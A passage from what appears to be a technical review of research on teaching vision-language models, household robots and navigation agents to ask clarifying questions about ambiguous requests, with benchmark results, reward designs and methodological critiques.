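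### Turning clear questions into ambiguous ones

To train a model to ask for clarification, researchers need ambiguous questions and a record of what the person meant. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025) started with clear questions about photographs from existing datasets and had GPT-4 make them ambiguous. In one of the examples they gave GPT-4, a question about the material of the umbrellas in a picture becomes "What material used to make them?" GPT-4 also wrote a clarification question for each item, such as "Are you referring to these colorful umbrellas in the picture?"

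The resulting dataset, ClearVQA, has 17,334 training questions and 4,025 test questions. Just under half of the test questions are meant to have an ambiguous referent. The others are vague about what the person wants to know or contain a misspelling such as "bush" for "bus".

GPT-4 also plays the answerer. Without seeing the picture, it compares the model's question with the reference question and replies "yes" if they mean the same thing and "no" if they don't. After three failed attempts, the model discards the dialogue and answers directly. The model has to guess what the person meant, since nobody can answer "Which one?" with yes or no. With four equally likely cups, the first guess would be right only a quarter of the time. Most of the benefit came from the first question, and the models seldom asked a really new one after a "no".

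Jian and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning to train two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, on a mix of dialogues. In some, an ambiguous question leads to a clarification question, a reply and an answer, while in others a clear question gets an immediate answer. They then applied *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same input and makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. The pairs favoured a clarification question over a direct answer when the original question was ambiguous, and the correct answer over an unnecessary question when it was clear.

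### Why the caption control matters

On the ambiguous test questions, the larger trained model, Ask-LLaVA-13B, scored 37.92 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with people's answers. When Jian and colleagues made it answer without a dialogue, it scored 31.61, about the same as the original LLaVA, so the training had not made it better at answering these questions directly.

But the dialogue might help even without clarifying anything, because a question about colourful umbrellas, for example, adds a description of the picture to the model's input. To test this, Jian and colleagues replaced the dialogue with "Are you asking about the image that", followed by a caption, and a reply that was always "yes". This exchange describes the picture but doesn't indicate what the person meant. The model scored 33.33, so the extra description can explain about 1.7 points of the improvement, leaving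 4.6.

The control doesn't fully isolate the value of the reply. Unlike a caption, which describes the whole picture, the model's own question names a particular object, and naming a likely object might help the model even if nobody answered. Replying "yes" to every question the model asked would have tested this.

Scores improved less on questions with an ambiguous referent than on misspelled ones. The smaller model's score rose from 29.83 to 34.72 on ambiguous referents and from 30.74 to 39.14 on misspellings. A misspelling usually has one likely correction, but a vague reference may fit several objects.

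After the first training stage, Ask-LLaVA-13B also scored fairly close to single-pass prediction, even though it could get information from the user. It scored 35.25 on ambiguous referents, compared with 34.04 for REPARE, an earlier system that rewrites an unclear question using details from the picture and never consults the user.

### Under-asking and doubtful labels

Jian and colleagues also mixed ambiguous and clear questions in equal numbers to see when the model would ask for clarification. When Ask-LLaVA-13B asked, the question was ambiguous 94% of the time (its *precision*), but it asked for clarification on only 54% of the ambiguous questions (its *recall*). These figures imply that it did so on 3.5% of the clear questions, so its main fault was asking too rarely. DPO raised recall from 45% to 54% and slightly improved precision.

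Some of this apparent under-asking may have been correct. For *AmbiSteer*, Riedler and colleagues had a student check 1,928 ClearVQA questions meant to have an ambiguous referent. The student labelled only 51.6% of them ambiguous and 32.8% clear, and the rest were uncertain or of poor quality. Jian and colleagues' volunteers, however, had judged 96% of such questions ambiguous. GPT-4 wrote the questions from captions, which often didn't show whether the picture contained a second possible referent. The exact share is uncertain because only one person relabelled the questions, but a model that asked only when necessary would evidently get a low recall on this benchmark.

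Still, Ask-LLaVA-13B seems to ask for clarification too rarely. Jian and colleagues picked out 400 ambiguous questions that people had written about photographs, and the model asked for clarification on only 41% of them. It scored 39.67 on these questions with clarification and 35.25 without it.

Volunteers also rated a sample of the clarification questions. Ask-LLaVA-13B scored 1.65 overall, compared with 1.30 for GPT-4o and 1.22 for GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. Only the ranking is informative, because the questionnaire describes a scale from 1 to 3 but GPT-4V averaged 0.85 for clarity, which is below the minimum. The clarity rating penalised open requests for more detail, which the GPT models often wrote. People who can reply in their own words may not mind such requests, since they can answer with a phrase like "the plain white one".

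### Choosing between answering, listing and asking

Jang and Kim trained models to follow their rule for vague questions. The model assumes the person means the prominent object if there is only one, lists the objects if there are two or three, and asks which one the person means if there are five or more. When it makes an assumption, it must name the object before answering. Jang and Kim's dataset, AQuA, has a level for each of these three cases, with questions that use a vague word such as "this", and a fourth level for questions that name their object clearly. No level covers photographs with four prominent objects, like the counter with four cups.

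GPT-5 wrote the questions and model responses, and people checked the test set. The training and test sets each have 3,600 questions, divided equally among the levels. After supervised fine-tuning, Jang and Kim used GRPO, one of the reinforcement-learning methods used on the shopping episodes, with only 60 examples. A smaller GPT-5 model gave each response a reward of 1 if it was the right kind, 0.7 if it was the right kind but misdescribed the picture, and 0 otherwise. The table shows how often models gave the right kind of response.

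| Model | Clear question | One prominent object | Two or three | Five or more | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, untrained | 97.1% | 0.1% | 33.3% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| GPT-5, told about the strategies | 94.6% | 59.0% | 10.7% | 4.8% | 42.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, fine-tuned | 99.6% | 92.2% | 61.3% | 82.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, fine-tuned, then GRPO | 99.6% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 86.3% | 86.3% |

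Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. GRPO made the model much better at listing but worse at recognising an obvious referent. In one photograph, people would take a question to be about the cat, but the trained model also treated a sculpture as a possible referent. When Jang and Kim doubled the number of GRPO examples, performance with one prominent object recovered to 86.4%, while listing fell back to 73.3%. Overall accuracy was 87.8%, so the extra training mostly replaced one kind of error with the other.

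The overall scores exaggerate how badly untrained models handle ambiguity. In a photograph dominated by a pile of chips, a model that correctly answers "crinkle-cut" gets no credit unless it also says that "this" means the chips. The results for images with five or more objects are better evidence, because a direct answer to those is a guess.

The dataset's wording also makes the task easier. Clear questions never contain words like "this" or "that", so a model can recognise them without using the picture. Riedler and colleagues predicted with 83.7% accuracy whether an AQuA question was ambiguous from its words alone. The trained model did about as well on photographs from another collection, averaging 87% across the four levels (Jang and Kim give 83.8%). But the same procedure produced those questions, so they probably contain the same clues.

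Jang and Kim also tested whether a follow-up would lead to the right answer. GPT-5 supplied a hint identifying the object for 100 questions that called for clarification, and the two trained models then answered 80% and 73% of them correctly. In the published examples, the hint restates the whole question clearly, for instance by asking about the person with the red umbrella in the centre. The test therefore mainly measures whether the models can answer a clear question, and there is no score without the hint for comparison.

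### Steering a model without retraining it

Riedler and colleagues left the models' weights unchanged and used *activation steering*. As a VLM processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Adding suitable numbers to these activations as the model writes can make one kind of reply more likely.

To find these numbers, they paired replies that asked or listed, the two ways in which people had acknowledged ambiguity in RACQUET, with replies that described a single object. They showed the model each pair as options A and B, recorded its activations with each option as the answer, and averaged the differences. If h is the activation at some layer and v is the average difference there, steering replaces h with

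h′ = h + αv

A positive α encourages asking or listing, and a negative α discourages it. The researchers studied asking with ClearVQA and listing with AQuA.

Steering had little effect by itself. On ClearVQA, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification on about 3% of ambiguous questions with steering alone, compared with 44% with a prompt alone and 92% with both. With both, however, the models also asked for clarification or listed possibilities on most clear inputs.

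The researchers made the steering selective by adding the classifier that predicts ambiguity from Qwen3-VL's activations. AmbiSteer sets α to a positive value if the classifier predicts "ambiguous" and to a negative value otherwise. The table gives averages over three models and both datasets. The overall figures for the prompt alone and for perfect labels are calculated from the separate results.

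| Method | Asked or listed when ambiguous | Asked or listed when clear | Responded appropriately overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | n/a | n/a | 61.6% |
| Prompt and steering | 86.4% | 66.3% | 59.0% |
| AmbiSteer | 73.6% | 17.0% | 77.0% |
| Steering with perfect labels | n/a | n/a | 87.7% |

Steering without the classifier was slightly worse overall than the prompt alone, so the fairest estimate of AmbiSteer's benefit is about 15 percentage points rather than 18.

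On ClearVQA, most of the remaining errors came from the classifier. Replacing its predictions with perfect labels would have raised the share of appropriate responses from about 74% to 92%. ClearVQA was a harder test than AQuA because its clear examples were questions that GPT-4 had tried and failed to make ambiguous. The classifier, which used activations, was right 77.2% of the time, compared with 59.2% for one that used only the words of the question, so the activations evidently contain some information about whether the picture makes the question ambiguous.

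On AQuA, most errors occurred even though the classifier was right. Some lists also misdescribed the picture, so a person choosing a cup from one could easily pick the wrong cup. For each model, only 26 to 31 of the 50 checked replies to ambiguous questions were both accurate and the right kind of reply.

### Asking often and asking selectively

In *Clarify or Answer*, Cao, Wen and Wang (2026) train a system to learn when to ask separately from what to ask. A controller decides whether to ask, and another model writes the question. The system mainly handles missing context, such as the country where a photo was taken. They trained the controller on their own dataset and then tested it on ClearVQA as well.

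The table compares how often several systems asked for clarification. The figures for clear questions in the first three rows are calculated from precision and recall. The last two rows include listing.

| System | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 44% | 19% |
| Ask-LLaVA-13B | 54% | 4% |
| Controller from *Clarify or Answer* (7B) | 81% | 75% |
| Prompt and steering | 86% | 66% |
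| AmbiSteer | 74% | 17% |

The test questions differ, so the systems can't be ranked precisely from the table. But the two systems that most often asked for clarification on ambiguous questions also did so on most of the clear ones.

Ask-LLaVA and AmbiSteer were the most selective about when to ask, and both had learned from clear and ambiguous examples in the datasets used to test them. The controller had not seen ClearVQA and did barely better than chance on it. Questionable labels may explain part of this result, but it is still a reason to doubt that learning when to ask about one kind of question transfers to another.

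The effect on final answers is less clear. On ClearVQA, Cao and colleagues' 7B system answered 20.5% of questions correctly when it always asked for clarification, 34.5% when the controller decided whether to ask, and 41.8% with a perfect controller. The real controller still asked about roughly 78% of questions, so the 14-point improvement over always asking came from skipping clarification on only about 22%, which is a surprisingly large gain. GPT-4o answered the clarifying questions by inventing a plausible reply from the picture, without knowing what the person had meant, so a good question could still get a misleading answer.

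### What the reward encourages

The size of the reward for asking can determine whether a model asks too often. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies pictures that lack the necessary evidence. For example, when blocks hide an object, the model can ask the user to move them. This involves a similar decision between asking and acting, though it isn't referent ambiguity.

Researchers trained models with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount r for a valid request. If a model's best answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p on average and asking earns r, so the model should ask whenever p is below r. With r at 0.5, it should ask when its best answer is less than 50% likely to be correct. With r at 1, answering never earns more on average than asking, however likely the answer is to be correct.

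The results for Qwen2.5-VL 3B fit this well. Before training, it made an average of 0.4 requests per example and was right 11.0% of the time. After training with r at 0.75, it made 1.2 requests and was right 38.6% of the time. With r at 1, it made 15.1 requests and seldom answered. On one of the seven tests, its accuracy fell from 55.6% with r at 0.75 to 5.4% with r at 1. A second model, LLaVA-NeXT, made only 3.7 requests with r at 1 and reached 40.7% accuracy, so equal rewards don't always have this effect.

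A fixed reward for asking does not depend on whether the reply helps. The same is true of the preference pairs in ClearVQA and the rewards in AQuA, where someone decides in advance which questions need clarification. If those labels are wrong, the model learns to ask at the wrong times. Khebour and Krishnaswamy avoid this in their shopping episodes, where a question is rewarded only if it leads to a better choice. Cao and colleagues partly avoid it with a reward component that gives a question 0.5 if the reply changes the system's final answer and −0.3 if it doesn't, but the new answer need not be correct.

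### Using a pointing gesture

*Plug-and-Play Clarifier* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an add-on for VLMs in wearable cameras such as smart glasses. One part asks about missing details, such as who a gift is for, and another tells the user to move the camera if the object is blurred or partly out of view. When a reference is ambiguous, a separate part uses the user's pointing to identify the object, without asking a question.

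The method finds the user's finger in the picture, estimates how far away everything is, and extends a line from the finger into the scene until it meets a surface. It then crops the picture to the hand and the area around that point, and gives the crop to the VLM with the user's question. On 500 examples of people pointing at things, this raised the accuracy of all eight VLMs tested by 3.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, improved from 67.4% to 72.6%.

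This improves single-pass prediction, with no further input from the user. Even with the best model, though, over a quarter of the answers are still wrong. According to Yang and colleagues, the method fails mainly on thin or reflective objects, where a bad distance estimate can make the line pass through the target. A clarification question would be a natural fallback in such cases, but the pointing part has no step for asking one.

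## Simulated homes: agents that ask before fetching or manipulating

A household robot may have to search several rooms before it finds more than one cup, whereas a model that answers questions about a photograph has every candidate in view from the start. After the robot asks which cup the user means and gets an answer, it still has to fetch the right one. Researchers study this whole sequence in simulated homes, where the simulator tracks the position of every object and can check whether the agent finished the task.

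### Learning from household dialogues

*TEACh* (Padmakumar, Thomason and colleagues, 2021) recorded pairs of crowdworkers doing chores in a simulator of kitchens, bedrooms, living rooms and bathrooms. The commander knew the task and could look up where things were. The follower could move around and handle objects but had to learn everything else by typing messages, and could ask anything. The dataset has 3,047 successful sessions, averaging 14 messages and 132 follower actions each, and covers 12 kinds of task, from making coffee to preparing breakfast. Researchers still use the dataset as a test bed, for instance in *Functional Cache Grafting* (2026).

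In two of the three TEACh tests, the model cannot ask questions. In one, it gets the conversation and actions so far and has to continue the task until the next message. In the other, it gets the complete dialogue and has to carry out the whole task. Both measure whether a model can use answers to questions that a person thought of. In the third test, two programs talk to each other.

Early success rates were very low. Padmakumar and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the followers, and in unfamiliar rooms its best version completed 7.8% of the partial tasks and 0.5% of the whole ones. A version that received images but no dialogue completed 3.9% of the partial tasks, so the dialogue evidently helped little. For the two-program test, they spent about 150 hours writing rules for a commander and a follower, which together completed 24.4% of the tasks. These programs exchanged the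 names of actions, so they had nothing to clarify. According to *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a trained follower paired with a simple scripted commander completed almost none of the tasks.

Min, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Copy the Teacher*, attribute part of this to imitation. In about 28% of the human demonstrations they checked from unfamiliar rooms, the follower put an object down and immediately picked it up again. The network trained by imitation did this in 47% of its tasks in unfamiliar rooms, sometimes ten or more times in a row.

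They also examined tasks in which the follower had to open something, such as a cabinet, to get an object whose location the commander could supply. These made up about a quarter of the tasks. None of the three models they tested ever completed one by using the commander's answer. Some succeeded anyway, because TEACh accepts any suitable object. If the commander says that the fork is in the cabinet and the agent takes a different fork from the table, the agent has the wrong referent but still gets full marks. The models completed fewer than 10% of these tasks in any way, so their failure to use the answer is not very surprising. But the scoring would hide the same mistake in a much better agent.

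### Asking about location, appearance and direction

*DialFRED* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) is a test in which the agent asks its own questions. It adapts ALFRED, an earlier set of household instructions without dialogue, into 25 types of short task, such as picking up a knife or going to the microwave and opening it. Crowdworkers supplied 53,000 questions and answers. The two workers who looked at each task seldom picked the same question (chance-corrected agreement was only 0.13), much like the experts who ranked questions on technical forums.

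The agent can ask where an object is, what it looks like or which way to turn. A program answers from the simulator's data, for example that the fork is behind the agent on the countertop. *HELPER-X* (2024), which tests a later language-model agent on DialFRED, notes that DialFRED requires the agent to handle a specific object, whereas ALFRED accepts any object of the right kind. A question can therefore establish which of two knives the person wants.

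One network, the questioner, chooses the questions, and another, the performer, acts on the instruction and the answers. The questioner first learned to imitate the crowdworkers' choices. Gao and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and penalties of 0.05 per question, 0.1 per unanswerable question and 0.01 per step. The table gives results in unfamiliar rooms. (They also report higher scores in familiar rooms, but they had tuned the questioner on those same tasks.)

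| What the agent asks | Success rate | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.3% | 0 |
| Random questions at the start | 27.9% | 0.81 |
| A random question when unsure what to do next | 29.5% | 0.52 |
| Every relevant question at the start | 32.0% | 3.24 |
| Trained questioner, at the start only | 32.7% | 0.37 |
| Trained questioner, every five steps | 33.6% | 0.71 |
| Trained questioner, every step | 34.7% | 21.39 |

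Asking questions raised success by about 15 points over not asking, and roughly 6 of those points came from choosing the questions well. With 1,363 test tasks, the differences among the last four rows could easily be chance. The trained questioner clearly matched the effect of asking everything while asking about a fifth as many questions.

Letting the agent ask at every step, rather than every five steps, raised success by 1.1 points, which added 0.011 to the reward. It also led to almost 21 more questions, and the penalty for them outweighed that gain, even though Gao and colleagues had reduced the penalty to 0.002 per question to encourage asking. At the original penalty, the extra questions would have subtracted about 1.03.

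The success rate doesn't show how much of the benefit came from resolving ambiguity. Of the trained agent's questions, 65% were about location, 21% about direction and 14% about appearance. "Where is the knife?" can identify one of two knives, but it also helps an agent that sees no knife.

The questioner also adapted to its answerer, as some agents did in the guessing games. When the program answered only half of the location questions, the share of location questions fell to 47% and the share of direction questions rose to 38%. Success fell by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 for an agent that asked at random.

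### Asking for one particular cup

Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, designed a task called Ask-to-Act in which the request doesn't make clear which object the person means. A person might ask the agent to put "the cup" on the coffee table when the home has several cups and the person wants the green one. The dataset has five kinds of ambiguity, involving an object's appearance, location, size or combinations of these. The agent sees only what its camera shows, so it has to explore before it can list the candidates.

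At each step, the agent can go to a piece of furniture, pick something up, put it down or ask a yes-or-no question. It can ask only three kinds of question: whether the object is on a particular piece of furniture, whether it is a specific item, such as the red cup, and whether it is a particular size.

These forms are enough to ask good questions. In one example, a red bowl and a yellow bowl are on a dark table, and a blue bowl and another red bowl are on a light table. The agent asks whether the target is on the light table and hears "no", which leaves two candidates. It then asks whether the target is the red bowl, and either answer would identify the referent. If the four bowls are equally likely, each question provides one bit of information, the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

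### Paying for each useful question

Ramrakhya and colleagues trained LLaVA-OneVision, a VLM with only half a billion parameters, by reinforcement learning over 50 million steps. During training, a separate language model, Llama 3, received a text description of the scene from the simulator, including objects the agent had not yet found. It listed the sequences of questions that would identify the referent and the subgoals the agent had to reach, such as picking up the right cup. The reward at each step was

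r = 10 × success + 2.5 × subgoal + (1/K) × useful question − 0.05 × question over budget − 0.01

Each named event counts as 1 if it happens at that step and 0 otherwise, and K is the smallest number of questions that resolves the ambiguity. If a task needs three questions, each useful one earns a third of a point, up to a total of 1. Suppose there are four cups on a table and the person has said she doesn't want the red one. Asking about the blue one earns credit, but asking whether the cup is on the table earns nothing, because all four are.

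For comparison, they trained the same VLM to imitate about 40,000 successful examples. For each example, a program explored the whole home, a language model given the referent wrote the questions, and a planner moved the object. They also prompted GPT-4o with either camera images or text listing the objects and their locations. Each cell in the table gives the result in new scenes, then on new tasks.

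| Agent | Success rate | Efficiency score | Questions asked ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text about the whole scene | 56.1% / 47.3% | 50.5 / 37.4 | 3.2 / 2.3 |
| The same, with worked examples | 96.2% / 94.7% | 49.7 / 35.6 | 2.3 / 1.9 |
| GPT-4o, text about the explored part, with worked examples | 61.8% / 49.2% | 46.9 / 32.2 | 3.2 / 2.2 |
| GPT-4o, camera images | 25.2% / 19.8% | 20.1 / 12.5 | 1.9 / 1.1 |
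| Small VLM, imitation | 48.2% / 34.1% | 46.9 / 26.1 | 1.5 / 0.8 |
| Small VLM, reinforcement learning | 89.8% / 65.2% | 63.2 / 32.4 | 2.6 / 2.5 |

The small model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded far more often than any other agent that had to explore. But the comparison with GPT-4o on camera images is weak evidence about asking. A program that picked one of the cups at random and moved it with a perfect planner would have succeeded 37.3% of the time in new scenes and 23.7% on new tasks, which is better than GPT-4o did. So GPT-4o probably failed largely at exploring the home and carrying out the task. It succeeded about 95% of the time when given worked examples and a full text description. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, so its score with images is a poor guide to current models.

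Changing the reward for the small VLM gives better evidence, because the model and the task stay the same.

| Training | Success, new scenes | Success, new tasks | Questions asked ÷ minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final success only | 0% | 0% | 0 / 0 |
| Reward for subgoals | 34.9% | 16.5% | 3.8 / 2.9 |
| Full reward, but no questions allowed | 33.7% | 22.4% | 0 / 0 |
| Full reward | 89.8% | 65.2% | 2.6 / 2.5 |

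With a reward only for final success, the agent learned nothing useful. To earn any positive reward, it had to find the cups, ask suitable questions, pick up the right cup and deliver it, which an untrained agent is very unlikely to do by chance. A reward for the final outcome worked much better in the shopping episodes, but those agents had already learned by imitation to ask questions, and each episode took only a few text turns.

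The agent rewarded for subgoals asked more questions than the fully rewarded agent but did no better than a random choice with a perfect planner. A reward for picking up the right cup gives some credit to the questions that led there, but apparently too little and too late for the agent to learn which questions helped. Rewarding useful questions directly, with a small penalty for going over budget, raised success in new scenes by 55 points, even though the rewards for all useful questions in an episode total only a tenth of the reward for finishing the task.

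Without questions, the agent did about as well as chance, as expected if neither the request nor the scene contains a clue to the referent. The result therefore shows that the agent needed the answers, but not how dialogue compares with single-pass prediction when a careful reading of the request would help.

### Were the questions efficient?

The efficiency score in the table combines success with the number of questions:

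E = S / (1 + |R − K| + I)

S is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails, R is the number of relevant questions it asked, and I is the number of irrelevant or repeated ones. Suppose a task needs two questions. An agent that asks both, adds two irrelevant ones and brings the right cup scores 1 / (1 + 0 + 2) = 0.33. An agent that asks nothing and happens to bring the right cup also scores 1 / (1 + 2 + 0) = 0.33. A lucky guess and a successful but tedious conversation therefore get the same score, although the person might strongly prefer one of them.

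On new tasks, the trained agent scored 32.4, about the same as GPT-4o given text about the explored part of the scene (32.2) and lower than GPT-4o given text about the whole scene. The average score per successful task, found by dividing the score by the success rate, was 0.50 for the trained agent and 0.65 for GPT-4o with the partial text. The trained agent made up for less efficient questioning by succeeding more often.

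The imitating agent was the most sparing with questions. In new scenes its average per successful task was 0.97, so when it succeeded it had nearly always asked exactly as many questions as it needed. Ramrakhya and colleagues suggest that it may have failed more often because it asked too few questions. That is plausible for new tasks, where it asked 0.8 times the minimum, but in new scenes it asked 1.5 times the minimum and still failed more than half the time. It may just have been worse at finding and moving objects.

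The reinforcement-learning agent must have asked a great many surplus questions in some tasks and none in many others. One surplus question halves the score for a task, so the agent could average 63.2 in new scenes only if it solved at least 37% of the tasks with the minimum number of questions.

The rewards make this unsurprising. A surplus question lowers the reward by 0.06, including the step penalty. Training also discounts later rewards by 1% per step, so delaying the 10 points for success loses up to another 0.1. The total loss is about 0.16, so an extra question is worth asking if it raises the chance of success by around 1.6 percentage points. In the earlier example with two cups, the threshold was 5 points.

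(One published figure doesn't quite fit the formula. If every task needs at least one question, an agent that never asks can score at most half its success rate. The agent without questions had a success rate of 33.7% in new scenes and an efficiency score of 25.7, so some of those tasks may have needed no question.)

### Setting a question budget

People differ in how many questions they will tolerate, so Ramrakhya and colleagues trained separate agents with budgets of K, K + 1, K + 2 and K + 4 questions. They gave credit only for useful questions and penalized only questions over the budget. Agents with larger budgets succeeded more often but also asked more questions relative to the minimum.

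The agent can exceed its question budget but is penalized for doing so. The default budget is K questions, yet the main agent asked about 2.6 times that many. A person who wants at most two questions would need a hard limit or a much larger penalty.

They also compared success with the number of questions agents asked. For the reinforcement-learning agent, success fell as the number rose from 1 to 10, then rose between 10 and 15. They think the later rise suggests that an agent can resolve the ambiguity by asking many questions. But harder tasks need more questions, so this comparison can't show how one more question would affect success. The budget experiment is better evidence because the researchers set the limit themselves.

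*PACT* (2026), which is about a robot that assists a person over many days, does enforce a daily limit. One of its versions also learns from a reward for each decision to ask or stay silent. Correct silence earns 1 and wrong silence −1, while a question earns 1 − c if the robot needed it and −c if it didn't, where c is the cost of asking. If p is the probability that the robot needs the question, asking is worth p − c on average and silence 1 − 2p. The robot should therefore ask when

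p > (1 + c) / 3

With c at 0.1, the threshold is about 37%. With c at 0, it would still be one third, because an unnecessary question forfeits the point for correct silence. That may suit a person who hates interruptions, but it is too high for a robot that is about to put a metal bowl in the microwave. The reward also depends only on when the robot asks. When a question is needed, one that rules out no candidates earns as much as one that identifies the cup, whereas Ask-to-Act rewards only the second.

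### What fixed questions leave out

Ramrakhya and colleagues restricted the questions because a language model can then judge each one fairly reliably. They expect the model's rewards to be less accurate for open questions and don't know how accurate those rewards need to be. In a real kitchen, "What colour is it?" would often work better than a series of yes-or-no questions. The agent also never has to work out which distinctions a person would understand, since its objects come in only 14 kinds, such as cups, shoes and teapots, each in two or three colours.

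Fixed question forms are still common in new work. *ZeroHero* (2026) trains small language models on text-only household tasks, where the request may leave out the destination, the number of objects or what to do with them. The agent can ask about any of these or about an object's location. Each question uses up part of a limited allowance, and when none is left the agent must act.

The answers are easy to use as well. In Ask-to-Act, the same lists determine the rewards and the replies, so questions are judged and answered using the same description of the scene. Even replies from a user can be unrealistically helpful. When *OntoPlan* asked which juice was the new one, the user replied "I mean juice_357", which is the object's label in the robot's own records. The robot had also reached this goal with the fixed automatic reply, so the user's answer did not change the outcome. But when the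 user wanted the robot to move whatever had broken during cooking the day before, the robot succeeded only after the user said it was the oven.

### When the movements ignore the answer

Ask-to-Act also gives the agent ready-made skills, so once the agent decides to pick up the red cup, other software moves the arm. Many newer robots instead use a *vision-language-action model*, which turns images and an instruction directly into movements. A robot using such a model could ask the right question and understand the answer but still reach for the wrong cup.

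*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) tested this kind of model in simulation with an empty instruction. On tasks where the scene makes the goal fairly obvious, one model succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 100% when given the proper instruction. Another, π0.5, fell from 91.0% to 31.6%, and a third, SmolVLA, fell from 89.2% to zero. The models depend more on language when the scene leaves the goal open. On such tasks, π0.5 fell from 92.6% to 5.8% without an instruction. This is encouraging for clarification, which matters when the scene doesn't settle the goal. However, a high success rate on the more obvious tasks is no evidence that a model would follow the answer to a clarifying question.

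*ManipScope* (2026) describes an earlier test in which models given a different but feasible instruction in a familiar scene tended to carry out the task they had learned there. In one widely used set of training tasks, the object to be moved shifts by no more than 1.9 centimetres between starting positions, so a model can succeed by remembering where to reach. *ManipScope* found that in these scenes the instruction mainly affected which of the targets' training positions the model chose. If the person's cup is somewhere else on the counter, saying "the white one" may not be enough to get the arm there.

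*Ask-to-Clarify* (2025) trains a robot to ask clarifying questions and then produce its own low-level movements. To test such a system fairly, researchers would need to keep the scene and request the same, change only the answer, and check whether the robot picks up a different object.

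## Simulated navigation: agents that ask which object is the goal

Navigation tasks avoid the problem of arm movements that don't follow the answer. The agent only has to walk to the right object and stop beside it, so its stopping point shows which object it chose. The task is still difficult because the agent starts in a home it has never seen. It may pass several chairs before it reaches the one the person wants, or it may never reach it.

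### Asking for directions

Early work mostly studied questions other than which object is the goal. *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* (Thomason, Murray and colleagues, 2019) introduced Cooperative Vision-and-Dialog Navigation, a collection of over 2,000 dialogues between pairs of people in photorealistic simulated homes. According to *VISITRON* (2021), both people got a hint about an object in the goal area. The navigator could walk, ask a question or declare that they had arrived, and the guide could see the best next steps from a route planner.

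The agents that Thomason and colleagues trained on these dialogues didn't ask questions. They received the target object and a recorded conversation and had to infer where to walk. They did better when they could look further back in the conversation. *RMM* (2020), which trained programs to play both the navigator and the guide, notes that the original release had no test of interactive dialogue.

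Other agents request help themselves. In the VNLA task (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018), the agent must recognize when it is lost and ask an advisor, who replies with an instruction for the next stage of the route. In HANNA, from *Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019), the agent can get help only at predetermined places.

*DialNav* (Han, Min and colleagues, 2025) made the guide's job more realistic by having a guide who knows the building and the goal but can't see where the navigator is. The opening instruction may say only that the goal room contains a carpet. When the navigator asks a question, the guide first estimates the navigator's position, then gives directions from there (*Advancing DialNav through Automatic Embodied Dialog Augmentation*, 2026). If the estimate is wrong, even a good route from that position can send the navigator astray.

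Asking for directions is different from asking which object the person means. An agent that doesn't know where to look might ask "Which way now?", while one that has found several chairs might ask "Is it the chair with the blue cushion?" A guide who knows the goal can direct the agent to the right chair even if the agent can't tell it from the others. Better results after asking for directions are therefore weak evidence that the agent resolved an ambiguous reference.

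### How AIUTA decides whether to ask

In *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues, 2024), the agent gets only an instruction such as "Find the picture" and has to reach one particular picture, asking the user open questions on the way. The benchmark, CoIN-Bench, has 1,649 episodes in scanned real homes, with an average of about five other objects of the same kind as the target per episode. The agent has 500 actions and must stop within 25 centimetres of a suitable viewing position. A VLM with a picture of the target plays the user. It can describe the object and its surroundings but can't give directions, because it has no map.

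Their agent, AIUTA, needs no training. It adds a set of checks to VLFM, an existing program that explores a home by heading for the unexplored areas most likely to contain the object. When VLFM's detector reports a picture, AIUTA goes through these steps:

1. A VLM describes what the camera sees. A language model then writes questions about missing details, such as what the picture shows, and the VLM answers them.
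2. The VLM says whether the image really contains a picture, choosing from "yes", "no" and "I don't know". AIUTA resumes exploring unless the answer is a confident "yes".
3. The language model writes similar questions about each detail in the description and removes the details about which the VLM is uncertain.
4. The language model compares the remaining description with what the user has said so far and gives the match a score from 0 to 10. AIUTA stops at 7 or above, moves on below 5, and asks the user a question in between.

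To measure uncertainty, AIUTA calculates the entropy of the VLM's probabilities for the three answers and divides it by the maximum possible, log 3. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.36, while 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give 0.82. Anything above 0.75 counts as uncertain.

The self-questioning and the option to skip poor matches worked best together. On a separate set of episodes, AIUTA succeeded 14.5% of the time with both, up from 9.2% with neither, and asked an average of 1.7 questions in successful episodes, down from 3.6. Every version could question the user, so the comparison doesn't show how much the user's answers contributed.

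Taioli and colleagues also compared AIUTA with VLFM alone. VLFM succeeded in at most 0.4% of episodes on each part of the benchmark, and AIUTA in 7–14%. The researchers attribute VLFM's failures to its inability to tell similar objects apart. But in their results for the largest part, VLFM stopped at an object of the right kind, whether or not it was the goal, in only 3.7% of episodes, while AIUTA reached the goal in 7.4%. Clarification alone can't explain that difference, and some of it probably comes from the checks that prevent AIUTA from ending its search at a false detection.

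### Scoring questions without the walking

*Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (Zorzi, Taioli and colleagues, 2026) introduced QAsk-Nav, which tests question-asking separately from navigation. The agent gets a description of the target and then sees pictures of objects one at a time. For each picture, it can accept the object, reject it or ask the user a question. The target always comes last, and a wrong decision ends the episode.

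The wrong objects are hard to rule out because an image-editing model made them by changing details of original photographs, such as the colour of a sofa or the plant beside it. The descriptions have six levels of detail, from "bed" to "blue patchwork bed near a wooden nightstand". The test set has about 400 episodes, with nearly five pictures each on average.

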